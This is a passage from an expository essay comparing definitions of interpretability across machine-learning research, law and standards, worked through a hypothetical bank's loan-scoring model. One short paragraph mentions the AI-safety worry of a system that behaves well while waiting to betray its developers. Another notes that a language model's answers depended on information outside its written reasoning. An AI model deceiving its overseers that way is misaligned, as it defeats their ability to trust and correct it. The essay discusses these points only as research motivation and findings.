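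The cultural uses of "mechanistic" describe the researchers more than the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe give the example of a popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, which classed a technique as mechanistic but the paper it credited for that technique as non-mechanistic. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the example of probing, which NLP researchers used long before anyone called it mechanistic, as many now do. The technical uses, however, can be surprisingly strict. Some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output, and even induction heads fall short of that standard because they are only one step on the path. A complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern.

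Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many members of the mechanistic interpretability community came from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether. They were often drawn by the argument that language models threaten humanity's existence and that understanding them more deeply could reduce the danger. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), whose authors work at AI companies, safety organisations and universities, states a broader aim. It seeks to understand the mechanisms behind a network's capabilities well enough to achieve concrete scientific and engineering goals, including greater assurance about how AI systems behave. A letter explaining a single refused loan would contribute very little to that assurance.

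Stephen Casper, also an author of that paper, once proposed a much looser definition. In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, he recalls defining an interpretability tool as "any method by which something novel about a system can ...". He then stopped caring about definitions, because he thinks engineers should judge every tool by what it helps people do. A test score, a known bias in the training data and a detailed map of a network's internals are all useful if they help improve the model.

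He illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure. In 2015, users found that a Google image model often labelled Black people as gorillas. In the parable, Alice analyses the network and publishes a detailed hypothesis about which neurons are responsible. Someone edits the model based on her hypothesis, and it starts labelling gorillas as people. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few Black people and suggests adding more. The retrained model mostly works.

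Casper invented the outcome, so the story shows only that the simpler approach can win. (A reader pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least until 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla.) His looser definition also counts even the test score as interpretability, so it no longer picks out the goals that, as Lipton observed, the score doesn't capture.

Casper anticipates an objection from AI safety that studying a network's internals could reveal a system that behaves well while it waits for a chance to betray its developers. He agrees that such deception is probably a big concern, but replies that AI can do immense harm without it and that mechanistic work isn't the only way to tackle it.

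### Law and standards

*Article 13* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately" (European Commission text, consolidated to 27 July 2026). A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that buys a scoring model. The article concerns the output and does not limit how complicated the model may be.

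Much of what it requires would be unusual in a machine-learning paper on interpretability. The provider, which supplies the system, must give the deployer instructions that cover its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The instructions must also include information about how to explain an output, but only "where applicable". A neural network could probably comply if it had good documentation, and even a two-rule model would not comply without instructions.

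People affected by a decision have a separate right to an explanation under *Article 86*, also in the Commission's text. It applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) sets a more demanding test on behalf of European consumer organisations: the information must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Article 86 doesn't state this requirement, and a letter could explain a decision clearly without giving an applicant anything to dispute.

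The Act's list of high-risk uses, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud. The duties in Article 13 don't yet bind the companies that supply these systems to lenders. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for credit assessment and similar uses. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

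The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework uses "explainability" for an account of a system's mechanisms and "interpretability" for the meaning of its output given the system's purpose. This is roughly the reverse of what most of the NLP specialists told Dhaini and colleagues. A company could therefore follow NIST's guidance on interpretability without doing any of the work that a mechanistic researcher means by the word.

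### One loan model, six verdicts

Suppose that a bank in the EU scores applications with a logistic regression. The model has 150 inputs, labelled V1 to V150 because the supplier anonymised them, and many of the inputs are correlated. Its score is the usual weighted sum plus a constant:

score = b + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₅₀V₁₅₀

It then converts the score into a probability of default, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The supplier used regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the prediction error that training minimises. The penalty is λ(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₁₅₀²), where λ is a positive number that the supplier chooses.

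This is a linear model, and many researchers would call it interpretable without looking any further. The verdict changes with the question.

**Simulatability.** A clerk could do the calculation by hand, but at ten seconds for each of the 150 inputs, it would take 25 minutes, with many chances for error. Few people would call that reasonable for one application, and nobody could keep 150 weights in mind.

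The model fails the test of decomposability at the first input, because nobody at the bank knows what V12 is. Its weight therefore has no meaning to them either.

The model does very well on **algorithmic transparency** because the penalty ensures that there is exactly one best set of weights. Suppose that V12 and V87 are exact copies of each other. Predictions then depend only on the sum of their two weights. If the sum is 0.8, the supplier could split it as 0.4 and 0.4, or as 0.8 and 0, without changing any prediction. But the penalty is smaller for the even split, since 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, while 0.8² + 0² = 0.64. The same reasoning rules out every other tie. Another common penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, is 0.8 for both splits, so it doesn't break the tie and can't guarantee a single best set of weights.

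A post-hoc explanation can break down a linear model's score exactly. If V12 has a weight of 0.4 and the applicant's value is 2 above average, V12 adds 0.8 to the score compared with an average applicant. But V87 is a copy of V12, so a version of SHAP that accounts for correlation could credit V87 with part of the effect even if its weight were zero. Either way, the bank gets a ranked list of anonymous labels, which a developer can use to find errors in the data but an applicant can't use.

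**Causal insight.** Now suppose that V12 is a person's total debt and V87 is the number of credit cards they hold. The two nearly always rise together, but only debt causes people to default. Training can still give each a weight of about 0.4. Like the fever in the medical case, the number of cards then affects the model's output but not the real outcome, so an applicant who closes a card gets a better score without becoming more likely to repay.

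Article 86 requires a clear and meaningful explanation, and a letter saying "we refused your application because V12 was too high" hardly gives one. If the supplier gives the bank a key to the variable labels, the letter can say that the applicant's debt was too high, which on a plain reading is one of the main elements of the decision. The model's weights are the same in both cases, so whether the bank can give an adequate explanation depends on whether it has the key.

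| Test | Question about this model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Can a clerk work out a score in reasonable time? | Barely: about 25 minutes each |
| Decomposability | Do the inputs and weights mean anything to people? | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Does training have exactly one solution? | Yes, with this penalty |
| Post-hoc explanation | Can someone break a score into contributions? | Yes, but only with anonymous labels |
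| Causal insight | Do the weights show what makes people default? | No |
| Duty to give reasons | Can the bank state the main elements of a refusal clearly? | Only with a key to the labels |

Fixing one failure often leaves the others in place. If the supplier reveals what the labels mean, the bank can write its letters and the model becomes far easier to decompose, but a clerk still needs 25 minutes and the weights still don't show causes. If the supplier instead keeps the labels secret and cuts the model to ten inputs, the clerk needs under two minutes, but the letters are as useless as before.

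A mechanistic researcher would find little to study in either version of the logistic regression. In its narrow technical sense, "mechanistic" refers to the intermediate steps inside a network, but a logistic regression goes straight from inputs to a weighted sum.

### Do the aims conflict?

Two groups can disagree about whether a model is interpretable even when serving one doesn't harm the other. Zhou and Danks sort people into three groups by their goals and describe what each group needs to understand.

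Affectees are people whose lives the system affects but who don't operate it, such as loan applicants. They need to know which changes to the inputs would have changed the output, but not how the system calculates it. Zhou and Danks give the function x² − y² as an example. One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another multiplies (x + y) by (x − y), and someone who only supplies x and y has no reason to care which program is used. Developers can provide the information affectees need, even for a deep neural network, by running the network on altered inputs.

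Users, such as loan officers, need to know what the output means and under what conditions the system works well. Much of this should be in the developers' design documents. Article 13 requires something very similar.

Anyone who wants to change or repair the system counts as an Engineer, whatever their job. Engineers need to understand the system's internal causes. Zhou and Danks thought in 2020 that deep networks were almost never intelligible in this sense, although much of the discussion about intelligibility was only about this sense.

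They suspect that these needs rarely conflict. Moving from Affectees to Users to Engineers mostly means adding information, and Engineers, too, often need to know what would have changed an output. Trade secrets also matter less than one might expect, because only Engineers need the details that companies most want to keep confidential. Kar and colleagues similarly think that neuroscience and AI can each pursue their own kind of interpretability independently.

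This is plausible if the question is whether one person can have several kinds of information. Zhou and Danks offer it as a conjecture, without data, and pay less attention to what happens when one person acts on information to another's disadvantage.

Some borrowers, for example, raise their credit limit to improve their debt ratio. Suppose an applicant owes $4,000 on a card with an $8,000 limit, so he is using 50% of it. The bank refuses him a loan and tells him, truthfully, that it would have approved anyone below 30%. He gets the card company to raise his limit to $16,000. He now uses 25% and gets the loan, although he owes as much as before and is no more likely to repay. If enough applicants do the same, the percentage of the limit used stops predicting default. The explanation that gave the applicant what Zhou and Danks say he needs has then made the model worse for the bank.

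The bank could protect the model by keeping its reasons vague, but that would hurt applicants. It could also replace the input with the amount people owe, which they can lower only by repaying some of it. The conflict therefore comes partly from poor inputs. It eases as the inputs get closer to the real causes of default, but banks seldom know those causes well enough to eliminate it.

A simplification that helps one community can also mislead another. Zhou and Danks accept that a false statement can make a system more intelligible to someone if it helps them reach their goals. Suppose the bank tells applicants that only five inputs matter, because the other 145 hardly ever change a decision. Most applicants can plan better with five inputs than with 150. But an auditor who relied on the same statement might miss that one of the other inputs is a proxy for ethnicity and changes the decision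 in a few hundred cases. In this case, the bank can avoid the problem by giving the auditor the full model.

People also often assume that intelligibility conflicts with accuracy. Zhou and Danks set out the argument that the intelligible models in any set of possible models are a subset, so the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model in the whole set. This is true, but it doesn't show how large the difference is, and for the FICO data it was about two percentage points. Zhou and Danks object mainly to the assumption that accuracy is the only goal. A bank that has to explain its refusals may gain more from the explanations than it loses from two extra errors per hundred applications.

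### How far human understanding unites them

Members of all these communities could reply that they ultimately want the same thing, for people to understand. Sokol and Flach base their definition of explainability on this goal. They describe a process in which people use what they already know to reason about transparent information, and which "engenders understanding in a selected group of explainees", the people who receive the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim's phrase "understandable terms" suggests the same goal.

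The reply has much in its favor. It explains why the 150-input model fails with applicants, who could see every weight and still understand no more than before. It also suggests that we can test a claim of interpretability by giving people the explanation and seeing what they can do that they couldn't do before. A letter that only reassures an applicant would fail this test.

But "a selected group" doesn't specify who the people are, and different communities have different people in mind. They also want to understand different things. A neuroscientist studies a network to understand the brain, and may not care how the network handles cases that no brain ever encounters.

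Communities also set different standards for understanding. Zhou and Danks count a system as intelligible to a user who has learned from experience when to rely on it, even if she can't put that knowledge into words. A loan officer might learn in this way that a model is unreliable for self-employed applicants. That is enough for her to refer those cases to a colleague, but not for an engineer to work out which weights to change.

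Some of what people call interpretability hardly involves understanding the model. Bob fixes the image model in Casper's parable without learning anything about how the network works. The bank's statistician can prove that next month's training will have exactly one solution without knowing what any of the 150 inputs means.

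## Could one definition serve every community?

A definition can be loose enough for every community to accept, but then it settles few disputes. Or it can leave the user and the purpose for each community to specify. Researchers have tried both, and a few think the field should do without a definition.

### A shared vocabulary

Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues wrote *A Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI* (2022) to give engineers and social scientists terms they could both use, partly to make regulation clearer. They call an AI system interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outputs into language people understand, without affecting the system's validity.

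*XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri and colleagues, 2021) defines two terms that others often blur. An explanation is the process of describing facts in a way that helps a person understand something about them, and an interpretation is the meaning the person then gives to the explanation. For example, a SHAP output showing that V12 added 0.8 to an applicant's score is an explanation, while the loan officer's conclusion that the applicant has too much debt is an interpretation.

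This second distinction is useful because it separates two ways to fail. The 0.8 could be wrong, or the officer could misread a correct 0.8. A developer can fix the first problem by changing the method, while the second calls for a better label or training for the officer. Nobody has to give up a method or a goal to adopt a vocabulary, either.

Neither vocabulary seems to have caught on, though. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, compare their own definition with several earlier ones, but not with either of these two. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, also review existing definitions without mentioning either, and conclude that the field has not agreed on one. Two papers are a small sample, but the NLP specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed still disagreed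 about whether the field's two main terms differ.

The vocabularies also don't settle the hard cases. Graziani and colleagues' definition is meant for judging a system, but it doesn't specify who has to understand the translation. An engineer could translate the 150-input loan model into a page of plain English that a colleague finds clear but an applicant can't follow. The *XAI Handbook* includes a person in its definition of interpretation, but as a result the definition describes what happens between a reader and an explanation, not whether the model is interpretable.

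### A mathematical definition

Barbiero and colleagues complain that existing definitions don't tell anyone how to design an interpretable model. They propose that a function is interpretable to a user if the function and the user reach the same result from the same inputs. Formally, let m be the model, let h be a function that represents the user's reasoning, and let τ translate between the model's variables and the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if, for every possible input x,

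τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

Barbiero and colleagues use the term inference equivariance for a match between two routes to an answer. In one, the model computes its output and someone translates it for the user. In the other, someone translates the inputs and the user works out the answer.

A loan model has two binary inputs. X₁ is 1 if the applicant has used more than half of their credit limit, and X₂ is 1 if they made a late payment in the last year. The model refuses a loan only when both are 1. One clerk reasons the same way, while another thinks the bank refuses everyone with a late payment.

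| X₁ | X₂ | Model | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | approve | approve | approve |
| 0 | 1 | approve | approve | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | approve | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The model is fully interpretable to the first clerk. For the second, it fails in one of four rows, which Barbiero and colleagues would call partial interpretability. So under this definition, a model is rated for a given user, regardless of the model's class. The definition resembles forward simulation, but covers every possible input.

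One weakness of the formula is that it sets no limit on effort. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, whose informal definition is one of those it is supposed to cover, asked that users predict a method's results correctly and efficiently, but the formula requires only correctness. The clerk who needs 25 minutes to score one applicant with the 150-input model therefore meets the requirement, as long as the arithmetic is right.

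The two routes can also match when the user has misunderstood the inputs. Suppose someone swaps the labels, so the first clerk reads X₁ as the late payment and X₂ as the credit use. All four rows still match because the model treats its two inputs identically. But if an applicant has used most of his limit and always paid on time, the clerk will warn him not to borrow more, when he actually needs to avoid a late payment. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with swapped Latin words and accept that choosing the right translation takes extra information.

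### Why nobody can check the whole table

Agreement on some inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest, so a full check has to cover every row of the table. With D binary inputs, the table has 2ᴰ rows. If all 23 inputs in the FICO data were yes-or-no questions, the table would have 8,388,608 rows, and a person checking one every ten seconds would need more than two and a half years without a break.

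Images need far more rows. Even a picture of 10 × 10 black-or-white pixels needs 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues mistakenly write that this is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰. Their conclusion still holds, because a computer that checked a billion rows per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

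To shrink the table, they assume that a small number K of intermediate variables, called concepts, carries everything in the inputs that matters for the output. They state this with mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If X stands for the inputs, C for the concepts and Y for the output, they require

I(Y; C) ≈ I(Y; X) and I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every input Xⱼ that is not itself a concept.

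The first condition means that the concepts carry roughly as much information about the output as all the inputs do. The second means that once the concepts are known, the remaining inputs add no further information about the output. The translation must also be sound, so that the model's concept and the user's concept apply to the same cases.

Suppose the loan model reduces its 23 inputs to two yes-or-no concepts, "overstretched" and "unreliable". The table then has 2² = 4 rows, and each row covers every applicant with that pair of values. According to a theorem in the paper, a check in fewer than exp(D) steps is possible exactly when all of these conditions hold and K is smaller than D.

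Someone still has to make sure that "overstretched" applies to the same applicants for the model as for the clerk, across all the original inputs. Developers usually do this by fitting the concepts to labelled examples. Barbiero and colleagues objected to checking the model itself on training examples because the result might not hold for new cases, and the same objection applies here.

Knowing the form of a model can also shorten the check. If both the bank's scoring formula and the clerk's are linear in 23 inputs, each has 24 numbers (23 weights and a constant). The clerk could compare scores on 24 well-chosen applicants, and if they all matched, the two formulas would agree on everyone. The 2025 definition doesn't require the user to know the model's form, but its successor does.

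### From one symmetry to a template

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, reduce the earlier definition to one of four conditions. A user's ability to predict the output is now "essential (but not enough)", because it doesn't show that the user understands the model's internal behaviour. They call the conditions symmetries, by which they mean transformations that preserve some structure:

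- Inference equivariance is the condition from 2025.
- Information invariance requires the model to keep only the information that the task needs.
- Concept-closure invariance requires the model's variables to mean what the user takes them to mean.
- Structural invariance requires the model to come from a set of functions that the user can reason about.

Their example for the last condition is a model that gives a high output when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A student can reason only in weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. For any such sum, the scores at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to 2b + w₁ + w₂, and so do the scores at (0,1) and (1,0). The model gives low outputs for the first pair and high outputs for the second, so no weights can reproduce it. A researcher can also use the term max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is zero except when both inputs are 1. The formula x₁ + x₂ − 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)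 gives 0 at (0,0) and (1,1), and 1 at (0,1) and (1,0). The model is therefore interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

A real student could memorise those four rows in a minute. Whether the model counts as interpretable depends on what the student is assumed to be able to do, and Barbiero and colleagues treat the user's set of possible mental models as given. Someone would have to find that set by studying students, because it can't be derived mathematically.

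*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about this, offering a template for producing definitions. The user states premises about what counts as interpretable for some person or group. The premises become symmetries, which become constraints that a developer can add to the training objective or build into the model's architecture. The paper compares changing the premises to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but equally consistent geometry.

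They work out one such theory, for a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. It has three premises. Each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user. The model's output must depend only on those concepts. And the model must combine them in a way the user can follow.

The first premise can fail even for a concept as simple as "red". Barbiero and colleagues showed pairs of increasingly red images to models that handle both images and text, and asked which image was redder. Two of the models could change their answer when the images swapped places. They also tested the second premise on a language model that wrote out its reasoning along with its answer. They found that its predictions depended largely on information outside the written reasoning.

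For the third premise, they describe each set of functions by a transformation that leaves its members unchanged. If the user can follow only linear formulas, the transformation replaces the value at each point by the average of the values on either side:

f(c) = ½(f(c + δ) + f(c − δ))

Suppose that each late payment deducts 2 points from an applicant's score. Two late payments deduct 4 points and four deduct 8, and the average, 6, is the correct deduction for three. If the deduction were the square of the number of late payments, the average of 4 and 16 would be 10, but three late payments would deduct 9, so the formula fails the test.

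However, every linear model passes, including the one with 150 inputs, so even a symmetry that describes a class exactly may not identify which of its members a person can follow. To exclude that model, the premises would also have to limit the number of inputs, and someone would have to decide whether a particular user can follow a model with seven inputs or with 20.

Barbiero and colleagues sensibly argue that once the premises are fixed, proof or measurement can determine whether a model meets them, while the choice of premises depends on people and calls for user studies. In principle, the template therefore rates a model for a given user, but their comparison of published work rates whole methods. The comparison marks linear models and decision trees as failing all three symmetries, because they rely on the assumption that their inputs are concepts people understand. It gives the same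 rating to almost all of mechanistic interpretability, including induction heads.

Those crosses mean that a method doesn't guarantee the property, so a particular decision tree with clear inputs could still have it. Even so, the favourite examples of two communities, designers of simple models and mechanistic researchers, fail a standard meant to unify the field. Both groups would probably reply that they never had these premises in mind.

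The paper's other large claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The evidence comes from small language models trained on children's stories. A model that predicted the next word only through labelled concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of an ordinary model. The researchers then added a second component that could use any information, and trained it so that it couldn't disturb the first. This closed most of the gap, but when they switched the second component off, performance fell back to roughly the level of the concepts alone. The combined model is accurate mainly because of the part that the concepts don't explain, so there still seems to be a trade-off, now between the model's two components.

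### Definitions by domain

Rudin and colleagues don't look for one set of premises, because they let people choose the constraints for each application. Laub and colleagues adapt their formula as follows:

minimise (1/n) Σ loss(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + C × penalty(f), subject to constraint(f)

The first term is the average error of the model f over n past cases. The penalty grows as the model becomes less interpretable, and the number C sets how much accuracy people will give up to reduce it. The constraint rules some models out altogether.

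For a loan model, the penalty could be the number of rules. Suppose one model has two rules and an error rate of 28%, and an invented one has 30 rules and an error rate of 26%. If C is 0.001, the short model scores 0.28 + 0.002 = 0.282 and the long one 0.26 + 0.03 = 0.29, so the short one wins. If C is 0.0005, the scores are 0.281 and 0.275, and the long one wins. The formula doesn't determine C or whether rules are the right thing to count.

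That freedom is attractive because different models need different conditions. A limit on the number of inputs makes sense for a credit score but not much sense for a model whose inputs are pixels. Domain experts can also set the conditions. Laub and colleagues use the approach for insurance premiums and choose six requirements. Among other things, the model must show the exact effect of each rating factor, such as a driver's age, and of any interaction between factors, and it must leave out factors that hardly matter. They add practical requirements such as monotonicity, which means that the output moves in only one direction as an input increases.

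A model built from small neural networks can meet these requirements if each network handles only one or two factors. Nobody has to know what the individual weights mean. Laub and colleagues would call such a model interpretable, although it fails Lipton's test of decomposability, which requires every parameter to be understandable.

They argue that a fixed list reduces subjective disagreement, because a model either satisfies all of the requirements or doesn't. This does make the verdict easier to reproduce, but they based the list partly on classical pricing models that people already regard as interpretable. If customers find those models hard to understand, new models that are equally hard will also satisfy the list. The verdict also applies to a whole domain, which contains several kinds of user. In insurance, an actuary can read 40 curves, but a customer probably can't.

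Barbiero and colleagues object that the constraint view includes no systematic way to derive the constraints. They also think that Rudin and colleagues give too much weight to sparsity, the use of few inputs or rules, although Rudin has written that sparsity is useful only in some domains.

Kevin Murphy goes further than the constraint view in his textbook *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (2023). According to Barbiero and colleagues, he claims that there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability "and there never will be". They reply that this describes the field as it is today. Three of their four symmetries refer explicitly to a human user, so they believe that a definition can depend on the user and still be mathematical and universal.

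The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Economists could agree that a flat is "affordable" if the rent is below some share of the tenant's income. That definition would apply everywhere, but using it to judge a particular flat would require knowing the tenant's income and settling on the share. The symmetry programme offers a similar kind of definition for interpretability. If Murphy means that no formula can determine whether a model is interpretable without information about the user, Barbiero and colleagues already agree with him. If he means that nobody can write down a general formula that includes the user as a variable, they have at least produced a candidate, although they concede that their list of symmetries may be incomplete.

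### Doing without the word

Krishnan (2020), a philosopher, argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when people apply them to algorithms. Without an adequate account of the concept, nobody can tell whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. She also thinks the word does harm, because people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they describe the lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook other ways to reach that goal.

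A bank that worries about discrimination, for example, could compare refusal rates for applicants who differ in ethnicity but have similar finances, even if nobody understands its model. Casper similarly advises engineers to judge tools by what they help people do.

Krishnan's proposal works best when people can name the goal in advance. Lipton argued that people often ask for interpretability because they can't name it. Before the pneumonia model, a hospital would hardly have thought to test whether asthma lowered the predicted risk of death, but a doctor who could read the model might have noticed this without looking for it. The proposal is therefore more convincing for a known risk, such as ethnic discrimination, than for errors nobody has imagined. It also provides no interpretability rating for a class, a model, or a model for a given user, because Krishnan holds that there is nothing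 definite to rate.

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) choose not to define "interpretable". They assume that somebody has already marked some of the possible models as interpretable, and ask what happens to accuracy if training may choose only from those.

Zhou and Danks pointed out that the best model in a subset can't beat the best model in the whole set. But training doesn't reliably find the best model, because it sees only a limited number of cases, and a larger set offers more models that fit those cases by luck. A standard bound from learning theory shows the size of the effect. With N models and n cases, there is a 95% chance that every model's error on the training cases lies within

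√((ln N + ln 40) / 2n)

of its true error. With 10,000 cases, that is about 3 percentage points for a million models and about 11 for 10¹⁰⁰ models. The model with the lowest training error can be worse than the best available one by at most twice that margin. If the best marked model has an error of 28% and the best of all has 26%, the bound guarantees about 34% for the restricted search and only about 48% for the unrestricted one. These are worst cases, and training often does much better. They do show that a restriction can cost accuracy in principle and still improve the model that a bank ends up with.

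The marked set can be any set of models, not just a whole class, because the approach sorts models individually. It could include trees with up to five questions and exclude larger ones, or it could depend on the application. The theorems would still hold if someone marked every model with an odd number of parameters. The approach is therefore useful for studying what is lost by imposing a requirement, but it doesn't help anyone choose which requirement to impose.

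Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, turn from defining interpretability to grading the evidence for it. They do rely on an older account by Murdoch and colleagues for the basics, but most of their framework, called TRUST, consists of checks in five tiers:

1. The underlying model predicts well, and the method describes it faithfully and gives its users relevant information.
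2. Independent experts can review the method's output, preferably without knowing which results are real and which are controls.
3. The people involved read the output in the same way.
4. The method works on many datasets, including some for which researchers know the right answer.
5. People act on the output, and new experiments or other outside evidence confirm it.

The third tier bears most directly on whether communities can understand one another. Sanchez and Yu give the example of "bias", which can mean systematic error to a statistician and discrimination to a regulator. The FICO data contain an even better example, because a higher "external risk estimate" means a safer borrower. A letter might therefore truthfully tell an applicant that her risk estimate was too low. A loan officer would read that as a reason for refusal, but the applicant might well read it as a compliment. A researcher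 could discover the mismatch by asking both of them what the letter means, without first defining "interpretable".

The first tier matters too, because people can agree on what an output means and all be wrong. TRUST grades methods for interpreting models, so a good grade wouldn't show that any particular loan model is interpretable.

Sanchez and Yu grade four methods, all of which Yu helped to develop. They rate iterative random forests best. This method combines many decision trees to find inputs that act together, such as pairs of genes. One version proposed five gene effects and interactions for a heart disease, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them, which is impressive support on the fifth tier. The "robust" grade on the third tier has less evidence behind it. Sanchez and Yu argue that the method gives stable results and that its rules, written with familiar variables, are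 unambiguous to biologists. But they report no test in which different people read the same output, and biologists are only one of the communities that would have to agree.

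## Why are whole classes of models called interpretable?

Most researchers who call a model interpretable justify the label by the model's class rather than by a formal definition. For example, they say that people can understand a model because it is a decision tree.

Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognises only decision trees, rules and linear models as interpretable. They give a reason for each. A tree's layout shows which inputs matter most, because those tend to be near the top. Each rule makes sense on its own, so people can study rules one at a time. A linear model shows whether each input raised or lowered a prediction, and by how much.

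The same survey mentions exceptions. A path is much harder to follow in a very deep tree. In an ordered rule list, a reader can't understand the third rule without the first two, because it applies only to cases they didn't cover. Guidotti and colleagues also say that researchers pay very little attention to the complexity of individual models and mostly estimate it from the models' size. So the usual list helps a bank choose a class of model but is little help in choosing between two trees.

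### Charts and grades

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ranked the classes in a chart in its call for proposals on explainable AI. The chart shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. It is also unclear which algorithms a chart based on data would compare. A decision-tree algorithm from 1984 would probably be less accurate than a deep network from 2018, but that wouldn't show that interpretable models in general are less accurate.

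Rudin had a different experience when she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm would have. This is one project, and she chose it to make her point, but it shows that the trade-off on the chart doesn't always hold.

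The statistician Leo Breiman wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+", though he thought them only good, not great, at prediction. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes him and objects that he judged all decision trees by the ones that CART, an algorithm from 1984, produces. A modern algorithm can find better trees. That objection is about accuracy, but his grade for interpretability has a similar weakness, because it applies equally to a tree with five questions and a tree with 5,000.

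### A score that mostly follows the class

Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tried to put numbers on the interpretability axis. They compared models that predict a product's star rating from the text of a review. Twenty experts ranked each type of model from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on simplicity, transparency and explainability. The Composite Interpretability score combines the average ranks with the number of parameters:

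score = 0.2 × S/4.60 + 0.2 × T/4.40 + 0.2 × E/4.50 + 0.4 × P/183,700,000

S, T and E are the average ranks for the three criteria, and P is the number of parameters. Each divisor is the highest value for any model in the study, which in every case belongs to BERT, a pre-trained language model. Despite the score's name, a higher value means a less interpretable model.

The experts ranked "logistic regression", not a particular logistic regression, so S, T and E are the same for every model of that class. Only P can vary. Logistic regression received average ranks of 1.55, 1.70 and 1.55, which contribute 0.067 + 0.077 + 0.069, or about 0.214 with rounding. (The published score is 0.22, and some of the other published scores are also slightly higher than the formula gives.)

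The bank's logistic regression with 150 inputs has 151 parameters, including the constant. A version with ten inputs has 11. The parameter term adds 0.0000003 to the large model's score and 0.00000002 to the small one's, so both scores round to 0.214. But a clerk needs 25 minutes to work through the large model and less than two for the small one.

Size has a weight of 0.4 in the study's score, but each model's parameter count is divided by BERT's 183.7 million, so size has almost no effect on the score of any other model. A logistic regression would need about 54 million parameters to score as badly as naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier that has 15 parameters in the study's table.

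Those parameter counts also look too low. The neural network in the study has hidden layers of 512 and 128 units and five outputs. Its published count of 67,845 parameters matches a network with only two inputs, but a model that reads reviews word by word would have thousands of inputs. Correcting the counts would hardly change the scores, though. A logistic regression with 10,000 words and five possible ratings has about 50,000 parameters, which add 0.0001 to its score.

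Atrey and colleagues score a model made of several parts by adding up the scores of its parts. They base the scores for the three methods of turning text into numbers (0.25, 0.50 and 0.75) on how people in the field generally see those methods, not on scores from the experts.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that accuracy generally improves as interpretability decreases, with many exceptions. Since their interpretability score depends almost entirely on experts' opinions about types of model, the result relates accuracy to each type's reputation for being interpretable. Those opinions could still be right, but they plan to replace them with something more analytical.

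An interpretability score doesn't have to depend on a model's class. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) proposes "decision complexity", which counts the nodes of a tree, the inputs of a linear model or the connections in a neural network. By this measure, the two logistic regressions score 150 and 10. A full tree ten questions deep scores 2,047, for 1,023 questions and 1,024 endpoints, while a small network with ten inputs, three hidden units and one output scores 33. The measure therefore doesn't rank the classes in a fixed order, although it's debatable whether a connection is as easy to follow as a question.

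### A defence from complexity theory

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) probably make the best case for comparing whole classes in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, because their case doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. They asked whether beliefs such as "linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks" have a mathematical counterpart. They count one class as more interpretable than another if answering questions about its models' predictions takes a computer less work. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

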